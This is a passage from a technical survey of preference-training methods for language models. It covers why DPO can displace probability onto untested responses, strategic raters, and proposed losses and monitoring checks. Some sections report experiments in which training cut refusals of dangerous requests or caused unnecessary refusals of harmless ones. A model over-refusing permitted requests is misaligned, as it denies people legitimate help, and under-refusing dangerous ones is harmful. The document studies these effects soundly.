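Im and colleagues found similar results for chat. The SFT term and DPOP are both designed to keep preferred responses likely, and both gave a lower length-corrected win rate than plain DPO on all three models. On the seven benchmarks, DPOP did better than DPO for all three models, and the SFT term did better for two. Keeping preferred responses likely may therefore preserve a model's existing knowledge but make its chat answers somewhat worse.

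However, the 4.1% for Llama with the SFT term seems to reflect a poor choice of settings rather than a property of the method. As the weight on that term shrinks, the method approaches plain DPO, which reached 21.7%.

A fall in y's probability is thus not a reason for distrust on its own. The stronger reason is that a change in shared parameters can worsen behaviour that the preference data do not cover and nobody tests after training. A likely example is how the model responds to dangerous requests phrased in unusual ways.

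### When honesty works against a rater

The claim about annotators should be considered separately because it concerns the quality of future data. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues worry that raters may withdraw honest answers or give tactical ones, which they compare to tactical voting in elections.

The earlier linear example shows that the incentive can exist. The embeddings are a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1), each response starts with probability one third, and training takes one step of size 1. Suppose a rater values a at 1, b at 0 and c at −1, perhaps because c is harmful, and has to compare a with b.

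| Rater's answer | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is better (true) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| No answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| b is better (false) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | +0.12 |

The honest answer gives the worst result, and the lie gives a better result than silence. The probability of a is the same either way, but the lie moves probability from c to b.

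This depends on the rater having answered only one question. Suppose the same rater also compares a with c and b with c many times, and the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rater's values as scores. Without a penalty, the weights approach −1 and −3, which give a, b and c scores of −1, −2 and −3. These are the rater's values minus 2, so the model has learned the preferences correctly and honest answers have served the rater well. When the model can express a rater's preferences, the incentive to lie comes from missing comparisons and should shrink as the rater supplies them.

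To benefit from the lie, the rater also has to know how the model represents all three responses. A rater who sees two texts on a screen cannot tell that a vote for a will help c.

### The no-show paradox

Voting theory has a closely related problem called the no-show paradox, in which a group of voters gets a worse result by voting honestly than by staying home. It can happen under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice.

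Suppose 27 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 30 rank them B, C, A, and 40 rank them C, B, A. A has the fewest first choices and drops out, the 27 votes go to B, and B beats C by 57 to 40. If four more voters join who rank the candidates A, B, C, then A has 31 first choices and B drops out instead with 30. B's votes go to C, who beats A by 70 to 31. By voting, the four changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

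Many people think that a candidate who would beat every rival in a one-to-one contest should always win. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every voting rule that guarantees this is open to the paradox once there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

A voting rule can respond correctly when voters change their ballots and still respond incorrectly when new ballots are added. Similarly, as shown earlier, IPO with separate scores responds correctly when an existing verdict is strengthened but can respond incorrectly when a new comparison is added to the dataset.

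The parallel is looser in two respects. First, a ballot in these examples ranks every candidate, so it shows that the new voters are worse off. A comparison between a and b contains no information about c, and a rater who likes c may be happy with the result. Second, the paradox arises from combining the wishes of people who disagree, and a lone voter would get their first choice under any reasonable rule. The linear example has only one rater, and the problem comes from features that the responses share.

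### Strategic raters in a monotone model

Even if updates were made monotone, raters could still gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a model has a separate score for each response, and every small step on a comparison is fully pairwise monotone. Other raters' comparisons have left a and b with scores of 2 and c with a score of −2. A new rater values a at 1, b at 0.5 and c at 0, and has to compare b with c. Training again takes one step of size 1.

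| Rater's answer | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is better (true) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| No answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| c is better (false) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

Falsely reporting that c beats b lowers the score of b, the main rival of the rater's favourite. Because the model already scores b well above c, the lie moves each of the two scores by 0.98, while the honest answer would move them by only 0.02. The model's response to the lie satisfies monotonicity, because it raises c relative to b.

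Voters use the same trick when they rank a strong rival last. It works well under the Borda count, which gives candidates points based on their position in each voter's ranking. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) cites earlier work which found that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count.

They study k raters with different preferences, each of whom labels a fixed set of examples and may answer as if they had other preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better, on average, by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and measure success by how much the raters value the final model on average.

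Two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof, and with one of them a single strategic rater can ruin the result in the worst case. The proof uses an example in which one rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and gains a large influence over the outcome by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where raters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, can in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of raters. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Either can serve the group very badly. This loss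 comes from disagreement between raters, not from non-monotone updates. With a single rater the bound is 1, so the result does not rule out a method that is both truthful and optimal.

Under stronger assumptions about which policies are available, a method based on medians can do better. It estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. If five raters' weights for a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 500, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3.

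The method is only approximately strategyproof because the estimates are uncertain. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on how well those comparisons cover the possible responses. This fits the linear example, where the rater gained by lying because they had never compared anything with c.

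### Where one rater's answers could matter

An incentive to misreport preferences does not show that raters misreport them. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters are strategic, while in the two papers on monotonicity the incentive is inferred from how the models behave. Misreporting would be difficult to observe, because a researcher would need to know what raters really prefer as well as what they report. Researchers could assign preferences to participants in an experiment, pay them according to what the trained model generates, and count how often they misreport.

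In a large dataset with many raters, each rater has little to gain from misreporting, because they contribute a small share of the comparisons, may never use the trained model, and cannot see what a single answer changed. When a language model supplies the verdicts, there is no human annotator to misreport.

The incentive is stronger where one person supplies much of the data and can watch the result. The extreme case is a model that learns one user's taste from that user's comparisons. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues have in mind the collaborative scoring of social media content, where contributors may care a lot about which items rank highly. Small specialised datasets are also exposed, because one person could label all of the data. The refusal experiment's roughly 370 training pairs would take one person a few days, and a developer who later added them to a much larger dataset might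 never check that person's answers against anyone else's.

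## Changes to losses, data and monitoring

Developers can try to prevent displacement by changing the loss, choosing different preference pairs or replacing the gradient step. They can also monitor training for signs of damage. Several of these remedies appeared in 2026, and nearly all the evidence for each comes from the people who proposed it.

The linear example with a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1) is a convenient test of the losses. One ordinary step on "a beats b" changed the probabilities from one third each to 0.31 for a, 0.19 for b and 0.51 for c. A good repair would make a more likely without moving b's lost probability to c, which appears in no comparison.

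### A likelihood term for the preferred response

The simplest repair adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

DPOP is a variant that applies a penalty only while y is less likely than it was under the reference model.

Let g_y and g_z be the gradients of log π(y) and log π(z), and let d = βσ(−m) be the strength of DPO's push on each response. With the SFT term, a small step of size η changes the log-probability of y by about

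$$\eta\,\big[(d+\lambda)\,\|g_y\|^2 - d\; g_y \cdot g_z\big]$$

A large enough λ makes this positive, so y becomes more likely. That satisfies only half of individual-probability monotonicity, because z can become more likely too.

The SFT term can also break pairwise monotonicity, which a small step on the DPO loss alone satisfies. Suppose g_y has length 1, g_z has length 3, and their cosine is 0.9, so their inner product is 2.7. The DPO part of the step raises the log-ratio of y to z by 4.6d, and the SFT term lowers it by 1.7λ, so the log-ratio falls once λ exceeds 2.7d. With β = 0.1, d is 0.05 at a margin of 0 and about 0.005 at a margin of 3. With λ = 0.1, the log-ratio therefore still rises at a margin of 0 but falls at a margin of 3.

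In the linear example, adding the term with λ = 1 changes the probabilities after the step to 0.36 for a, 0.22 for b and 0.42 for c. The preferred response now gains probability, but c still receives more than three quarters of what b lost. The term rewards a higher probability for a, wherever that probability comes from. The problem is worse with long responses, because y's probability is negligible and nearly all the rest can still move between, for example, refusals and compliant answers.

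The SFT term can also hinder learning when the preferred response is poor. DPO's push fades as the margin grows, but the SFT term has a fixed weight, so the model keeps learning to imitate the preferred response even if its own answers are better. This may partly explain why the SFT term and DPOP did worse than plain DPO on chat in Im and colleagues' tests, since most preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from fairly weak models. It can't be the whole reason, because OLMo-7B-SFT is also weak, yet its length-corrected win rate was only 2.7% with the SFT term and 4.4% with DPOP, against 9.0% with DPO.

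Researchers who developed a competing method reported those results. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

### Rebalancing the two pushes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, treat the upward push on y and the downward push on z as two separate quantities, d_y and d_z. For any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities, a gradient step moves the parameters along d_y g_y − d_z g_z. DPO always sets d_y = d_z. If the cosine ρ between the gradients is positive, then to first order y does not fall and z does not rise exactly when

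$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_z\|}{\|g_y\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_y}{d_z} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_z\|}{\|g_y\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses become less likely, and above it both become more likely.

With gradient lengths of 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.9, the band runs from 2.7 to 3.3. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses become less likely. Adding the SFT term with λ = 0.1 raises the ratio to 3 at a margin of 0, which is inside the band. At a margin of 3, however, the ratio is about 22, far above the band. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of drift with CPO, which includes such a term, and found that both responses tended to become more likely during training.

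Their remedy, reward calibration, works with many existing losses:

1. Measure the lengths of g_y and g_z.
2. Set the target ratio to ‖g_z‖/‖g_y‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale.
3. Multiply the push on y by the square root of the target ratio divided by the current one, and divide the push on z by the same factor.
4. Take the usual step.

At the target ratio, y rises and z falls to first order unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The method therefore satisfies individual-probability monotonicity for a small step on one pair. Both changes are proportional to 1 − ρ, so when the cosine ρ is 0.99, they are only a hundredth as large as they would be with perpendicular gradients of the same length.

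In the linear example, calibration gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.38. The probability of the preferred response, a, rises and that of the rejected response, b, falls, as intended, but c still gains more than a.

The practical version is less exact. It estimates gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapter layers (small trainable additions to a frozen model) and uses running averages over training steps because the estimates for single pairs are noisy. A pair whose gradients differ from the average can still fall outside the band. The proof also leaves out the effect of other pairs in the batch.

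Chen and colleagues report that calibrated runs more often raised or preserved the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one. The benefit to the finished models is less clear. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, the average score on six benchmarks was 24.3 without calibration and 36.4 with it. With a loss called DDRO, the averages were 16.5 and 36.3. However, the two uncalibrated models have identical scores on three of the tests, including 22.70% on ARC, a science test where guessing gives about 25%. These scores look like the result of failed runs or evaluations, particularly since the uncalibrated DPO model scored a normal 37.6% on maths problems.

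Calibration changed the Mistral average by −0.05 to +0.39 points for the other five losses, and the Qwen2.5-7B average by −0.05 to +1.33 points. The clearest gains were on the smaller Pythia-2.8B, where DPO's average on four tests rose by about two points and the calibrated model won 70.6% of chat comparisons against its baseline.

The added training time is modest. Training Mistral-7B with adapters took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and training all the parameters of Pythia-410M took 59 minutes instead of 50.

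### Holding the pair's total probability steady

N-DPO, which Im and colleagues propose, uses length-normalised probabilities. If π̄(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi(y \mid x) + \bar\pi(z \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)} \right)^2$$

This targets individual-probability monotonicity for both responses. Call the sum in the numerator T. Then

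$$\bar\pi(y \mid x) = T \cdot \sigma\big(\log \bar\pi(y \mid x) - \log \bar\pi(z \mid x)\big)$$

If T stays fixed and training raises the length-normalised ratio of y to z, y must become more likely and z less likely. In the linear example, suppose a model keeps the total probability of a and b at two thirds and reaches the same margin as before. It then gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.41, 0.25 and 0.33, so the probability of c does not increase.

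Two things weaken this in practice. The penalty only discourages changes in T and has no gradient until T has changed, so it does not affect the first step of training. Length normalisation also means that T no longer determines the total probability of other responses. Suppose y and z each have 100 tokens with an average token probability of 0.8, and training moves the averages to 0.9 and 0.7. T stays at 1.6, but the true probability of y rises from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Other responses have more than 99.99% of the probability both before and after, and the penalty does not constrain how it is divided among them.

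Im and colleagues also added the penalty to SimPO, a loss that compares average per-token log-probabilities without a reference model. Each cell in the table shows the result without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | DPO, win rate | DPO, change on seven benchmarks | SimPO, win rate | SimPO, change on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7%, 25.5% | −2.8, −1.0 | 26.3%, 26.1% | −3.3, −3.4 |
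| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7%, 25.0% | −3.3, +3.0 | 26.7%, 25.5% | +1.1, +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0%, 9.9% | −1.6, +0.7 | 5.2%, 8.7% | −0.7, −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, which makes it the most consistent of the new losses. The gain for Llama, from 21.7% to 25.0%, is a relative improvement of 15%, not over 20% as the paper claims. The results for SimPO are mixed. N-DPO needs no extra model, but developers have to tune the weight λ.

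### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF is an f-divergence. An f-divergence averages f(t) over the reference model's responses, where t is a response's new probability divided by its reference probability. For KL, f(t) = t log t. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other functions, including some nonconvex ones, also lead to a loss like DPO's, with β f′(t) as the score.

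They also explain why DPO permits displacement. Minimising the DPO loss is equally consistent with a version of RLHF in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, so that version's penalty is smallest when every response in the dataset has lost 63% of its probability. They prove that the optimal model lowers the probability of every response in the dataset by at least that much if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it.

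To avoid this, f must have its minimum at t = 1 or higher. The condition is necessary but they do not prove it sufficient. Their own choice is f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives a loss called SquaredPO, with the score β(log t)/t. The slope of this score with respect to u = log t, relative to the slope of DPO's, is (1 − u)e⁻ᵘ:

| Change in log-probability since the start, u | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
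| Slope of the score relative to DPO's | 22 | 5.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |

A preferred response that has lost 2 units of log-probability therefore gets a much stronger upward push than it would under DPO with the same margin. But once a response has gained more than 1 unit, the slope is negative, so the loss pushes a preferred response back down and a rejected response further up. This violates monotonicity even if the two responses share no parameters.

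SquaredPO also stops changing the log-probabilities much sooner. With β = 0.01, DPO reaches a margin of 3 only when the two changes in log-probability differ by 300 units. SquaredPO reaches that margin when the rejected response's log-probability alone has fallen by about 4.3 units.

Pipano and colleagues used adapters to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare its summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's. χPO is an earlier loss based on another f-divergence.

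| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the collapse that occurred with longer DPO training, but it barely improved on the untrained model. After one pass, SquaredPO scored 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 29.6%. SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, but by less than DPO did.

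The method adds no new settings to tune, but the experiment used β = 0.01 for both losses, which is a very weak penalty for DPO. A comparison with DPO at a higher β would show whether the benefit comes from the new divergence or from weaker optimisation.

### Losses for images and for safety

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that answer questions about images. The preferred and rejected responses often share correct words for what the image shows, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also make those words less likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues expect the model to then rely on familiar phrasing instead of the image and describe things that are not in it.

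ACPO weakens only the downward push. If r_y and r_z are the DPO scores, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_y - \hat\alpha\, r_z\big), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{r_y - \delta\,(|y|+|z|)}{r_z} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1}$$

where |y| and |z| are the lengths in tokens, δ sets the target margin per token, and training treats α̂ as a constant. Suppose the target margin is 2. If r_y = −1 and r_z = −2, the margin is only 1, so α̂ is 1 and the step is an ordinary DPO step. If r_y = 0.5 and r_z = −3, then α̂ is 0.5 and the downward push is half as strong.

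The preferred response can therefore still become less likely before the margin reaches its target. The downward push on the rejected response can also disappear, because α̂ drops to zero if that response becomes more likely than it was at the start while r_y is below the target.

Huang and colleagues report that, on InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, ACPO reversed the fall in the preferred responses' scores and generally beat other losses on hallucination tests. They do not prove any form of monotonicity. The roughly 320,000 preference pairs belong to their company, SenseTime, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly.

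Suan, a loss for safety training from Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, has two parts:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(z \mid x) + \tau\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{v \in \{y,z\}} \log \cosh\left(\tfrac12 \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)}\right)$$

The first part concentrates on pairs where the rejected response is still more likely than the preferred one. The second part pulls both responses towards their original probabilities, with a strength of at most β/2. This pull limits displacement, but it also resists increases in the probability of y.

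Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight families of open models and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. In their tests, Suan made models almost as resistant to harmful requests as DPO did, with better answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests. They ran the competing methods on default settings but chose Suan's by experiment, which favours Suan. But when they varied β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama 3.1, Suan again did better on harmless requests and answer quality. In the same test, DPO's answers deteriorated badly at β = 0.01, the setting Pipano and colleagues used.

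DPO made models refuse too much in Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, whereas it led to too little refusal in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. The preferred responses became less likely in both cases, though Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked them in only one model.

| Change to the loss | What it tries to ensure | What theory supports | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | y becomes no less likely | holds for a small step on one pair if λ is large enough | one weight to tune |
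| Reward calibration | y rises and z falls | holds for a small step on one pair with exact, non-parallel gradients | 4% to 18% more training time in two examples |
| N-DPO | y rises and z falls | follows from a rising ratio if the pair's total stays exactly fixed | one weight to tune |
| SquaredPO | y becomes no less likely | a necessary condition only | none |
| ACPO | y becomes no less likely | weaker push on z, but no guarantee for y | one target to tune |
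| Suan | y and z stay near their original probabilities | bounded pull towards them, but no guarantee for y | one threshold to tune |

None of these losses targets fully pairwise monotonicity, which also covers responses outside the pair.

### Choosing the preference pairs

The disentanglement band is another reason to avoid very similar pairs, because it narrows as their gradients become more aligned. When the two gradients have equal length, the band runs from 0.5 to 2 for a cosine of 0.5, but only from 0.95 to 1.05 for a cosine of 0.95. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that filtering by CHES score prevented the drop in refusals.

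When filtering out similar preference pairs, the measure of similarity matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, removed UltraFeedback pairs whose two answers had log-probabilities that differed by at most 3 under the reference model. Across four models, this changed DPO's length-corrected win rate by less than half a point in either direction. Two very different answers can have similar probabilities, so this filter does not reliably find the pairs that cause trouble.

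The two responses in a pair should also differ in the respect the developer cares about, as the light revisions did in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. For refusals, it makes sense to pair a refusal with a compliant answer. From a pair of refusals, the model can learn something about style at best, and training on such pairs carries the risk seen in the refusal experiment.

On-policy responses help because the rejected ones are less likely to have a very low probability when training starts, but they did not prevent displacement in the refusal experiment or in GRPO. They also take more work, since the developer must generate and judge new responses for each model.

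Graded comparisons would record how much better y is, so a GBT loss could settle at a finite margin. Weak verdicts also do less damage than strong ones, as the linear example showed. But grades limit the fall without preventing it, and raters would need more time to supply them.

### Testing random changes instead of following the gradient

Chen and colleagues do not want to throw similar pairs away. Their method, ComPO, is a zeroth-order method, which means that it tries out changes to the parameters instead of computing a gradient. It works in these steps:

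1. Train the model with DPO on the pairs whose log-probabilities differ by more than 3.
2. Take a batch of the remaining pairs and try 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the output layer.
3. Count a change as a success if the average log-probability of the preferred responses rises and that of the rejected responses falls.
4. Move the output layer towards the successful changes and away from the others, ignoring very small components.
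5. Skip the move if no more than 20% of the changes succeeded.

The test in step 3 checks for individual-probability monotonicity in batch averages, but an average can rise while some preferred responses in the batch become less likely. ComPO also applies the test only to the random trials, not to the combined move.

The 20% rule is also stricter than it looks. For small changes, the chance that a random direction succeeds is the angle between the two average gradients divided by 360 degrees. This is 25% for perpendicular gradients and about 7% for a cosine of 0.9. More than 20% of the trials will usually succeed only if the angle exceeds 72 degrees, or a cosine below about 0.31. ComPO therefore probably skips the batches where the two gradients point in the most similar directions, so part of its protection is another form of filtering.

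A theorem shows that the basic version gets close to a stationary point of some hidden objective, but one of its assumptions cannot hold for an ordinary model. The assumption is that a change passes the test exactly when it lowers the objective. Suppose a change raises the log-probability of y by 2 and that of z by 1. Neither this change nor its reverse passes the test, so the change must leave the objective the same. The same is true of a second change that lowers the log-probability of y by 1 and that of z by 2. Together, the two changes raise y by 1 and lower z by 1, which passes the test and so must lower the objective. But the objective cannot fall if neither change alters it, so the assumption fails for any model that can make these changes.

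The case for ComPO therefore rests on measurements. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on filtered pairs | Filtered pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

The gains are consistent on this benchmark, but on Arena-Hard, another chat test, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 10.5%, down from 14.4% with DPO. Chen and colleagues also tracked single pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the changes were in the right direction but tiny. The preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.76 to at most −46.73 in the trials, and the rejected one's fell from −47.41 to no lower than about −47.53.

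ComPO needs a lot of computing power, and its experiments used 30 A40 GPUs. A newer online version also samples the model's current responses and takes smaller steps when they have drifted from the reference model. This gives some control over responses outside the preference pairs, but it measures only how far the model has moved, not the quality of the new responses.

### Checks before training

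Developers can also use the gradient condition as a check before training, by sampling some pairs, computing the two gradients and seeing whether DPO's ratio of 1 lies inside the band. In a test that Chen, Wu and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B, gradients from the output side alone gave a similar band to full gradients, so the check can take fairly little compute. But developers have to repeat it because the gradients change during training. The check also doesn't account for the influence of other pairs or of responses outside the data. In the linear example, c still gained the most even though calibration put the ratio in the middle of the band.

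Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, propose a check that needs no gradients. It applies when the developer cares about some cost that can be measured for each response, such as length, errors or harmfulness. Let Δc be the cost of the preferred response minus the cost of the rejected one. The diagnostic is

$$B = \frac{\text{sum of } |\Delta c| \text{ over pairs with } \Delta c < 0}{\text{sum of } \Delta c \text{ over pairs with } \Delta c > 0}$$

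If B is below 1, Liu and Yan expect DPO to raise the cost. For example, the preferred response is the longer one in 57% of the pairs in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Suppose it is 100 words longer on average in those pairs and 80 words shorter on average in the other 43%. Then B is (43 × 80)/(57 × 100), or about 0.6, and training should make answers longer. B is below 1 exactly when preferred responses have a higher average cost than rejected ones, so a developer can check whether B is below 1 by comparing the two averages.

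Liu and Yan's modified loss, CoDPO, uses B to set how much to reduce the weight of the pairs that raise the cost. At B = 0.6, these pairs get an average weight of 0.6, with the lowest weights for the most severe conflicts. CoDPO also adjusts the margins during training if the cost keeps rising. Liu and Yan report that the diagnostic was right in all six domains they tested, and that CoDPO reduced the rise in cost in four of them while mostly preserving what DPO learned from the preferences.

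The diagnostic relies on the model moving towards the preferred kind of response, which does not happen in harmful displacement. In the refusal experiment, a refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer, and all other pairs were ties on that measure. No pair had a higher cost for the preferred response, so B would have been infinite and the dataset would have passed. The models nevertheless refused far less often after training.

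### Checks during and after training

The cheapest check during training is to record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately, alongside the margin. DPO computes them anyway.

It helps to track individual responses as well as averages. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment with DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2%. If other models behave similarly, a developer can see after one pass which responses DPO will keep pushing down. These records don't show where the probability went. A developer can add a few fixed probes, such as the log-probability of a compliant opening to a dangerous request, but they cover only the harmful responses someone thought to write down.

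Generating answers to held-out prompts at several points in training takes more compute but is more informative. In Pipano and colleagues' test, it showed DPO's decline from 51.8% to 34.7%, while a single evaluation after the first pass would have shown no problem. Safety training needs its own set of held-out prompts, including dangerous requests in unusual wording.

That set should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, a developer who measured only resistance to harmful requests would have rated DPO among the best methods and missed the increase in unnecessary refusals. Developers should also check the quality of ordinary answers. At β = 0.01, DPO's output was so poor that the rate of successful attacks was no longer a meaningful measure of safety, since a model that cannot write a coherent answer cannot give useful help with a dangerous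 request.

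## Preference models with a proof of monotonicity

Some preference models guarantee that a vote for an item never lowers its score, whatever the rest of the data. They score a fixed list of items, such as videos, instead of generating text. The simplest are the generalised Bradley–Terry (GBT) models, in which each item has its own score. A later extension also uses raters' comparisons to score items that nobody compared.

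### Root law, loss and penalty

A developer who builds a GBT model has to decide how raters' verdicts would vary if two items were equally good. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues call this distribution the root law, f. It is normally symmetric around zero, since neither item has an advantage. If a leads b by a margin m, the model multiplies the probability of each verdict r in favour of a by an exponential factor:

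$$p(r \mid m) = \frac{f(r)\,e^{rm}}{\int f(t)\,e^{tm}\,dt}$$

If the only possible verdicts are +1 and −1, the chance of +1 is σ(2m), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores half the usual size. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues give σ(m) instead, a slip that affects only the scale. If the root law is uniform between −1 and 1, the average verdict is 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.67 at a margin of 3.

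To fit the scores, the developer minimises

$$\frac{1}{2v}\sum_w s(w)^2 + \sum_{(a,b,r)} \Big[\Phi\big(s(a)-s(b)\big) - r\,\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)\Big], \qquad \Phi(m) = \log \int f(t)\,e^{tm}\,dt$$

The first sum is the regulariser, which pulls every score towards zero and corresponds to a normal prior with variance v. The second sum measures how badly the scores fit the verdicts. The first derivative of Φ at m is the model's mean verdict at that margin, and the second derivative is the variance of the verdicts. This variance is positive, so Φ is convex and the whole loss has exactly one minimum.

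### Why separate scores are enough

Suppose a rater strengthens a verdict for a over b slightly, and let x_w be the rate at which the fitted score of item w changes. Differentiating the condition for the minimum gives one equation per item:

$$\frac{x_w}{v} + \sum_{d} \Phi''\big(s(w)-s(d)\big)\,(x_w - x_d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w = a\\ -1 & \text{if } w = b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

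where d runs over the comparisons that involve w. Monotonicity follows in four steps:

1. Add up the equations for all items. The differences cancel in pairs, so the changes x_w sum to zero. They cannot all be zero, so the largest is positive.
2. Let w be the item with the largest change. Then x_w/v is positive and none of the differences x_w − x_d is negative, so the left side is positive.
3. Only the equation for a has a positive right side, so w must be a.
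4. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that b has the lowest change.

Relative to every other item, the score of a therefore rises and the score of b falls. This is fully pairwise monotonicity together with the mirror condition for b, so the softmax probability of a also rises and that of b falls. The argument works for any dataset, so a large change can be treated as many small ones. It also covers adding a comparison that has the strongest possible verdict.

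This is a shortened version of the proof by Bareilles and colleagues. They and Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues write the equations as a matrix M acting on the vector of changes. Each diagonal entry of M exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row, which are all negative or zero. Because M is diagonally dominant in this way, the largest entry in each row of its inverse N is the diagonal one. The score of a therefore changes at a positive rate, N_aa − N_ab. Separate scores thus guarantee max-diagonal dominance, which a neural network may not have.

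### A Gaussian example

Take a normal root law with variance 1, for which Φ(m) = m²/2, and set v = 1. A rater prefers a to b with strength r and judges b and c equal. The scores at the minimum satisfy

$$2s(a) - s(b) = r, \qquad 3s(b) - s(a) - s(c) = -r, \qquad 2s(c) - s(b) = 0$$

The solution is s(a) = 3r/8, s(b) = −r/4 and s(c) = −r/8. We can also read it off the inverse matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 3 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \frac18 \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

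The first column minus the second is (3, −2, −1)/8, which gives the three scores when multiplied by r.

| Strength r | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.82 |

A stronger preference for a raises a relative to both b and c. In the linear example, the same loss with r = 4 instead lowered the probability of a to 0.12.

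Monotonicity does not limit how far one verdict can move the scores. The Gaussian model has no such limit either, so a rater who types 80 instead of 8 multiplies the effect by ten. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that if verdicts cannot exceed some maximum r_max, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the vector of scores by a distance of at most 4√2 · r_max · v, which is about 5.7 when r_max and v are both 1. They call this Lipschitz-resilience, and it matters for online platforms because people often misclick.

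### Items that nobody compared

Separate scores have a serious drawback when nobody compares an item. Only the penalty acts on that item's score, so the score stays at exactly zero. Because all the scores sum to zero, the model in effect treats the item as average. In the example with r = 1, an uncompared item d would rank above b and c however bad it was.

The same problem affects groups of items. Suppose raters compare excellent videos only with each other and terrible videos only with each other. The scores in each group sum to zero, so the best of the terrible videos can outrank many of the excellent ones.

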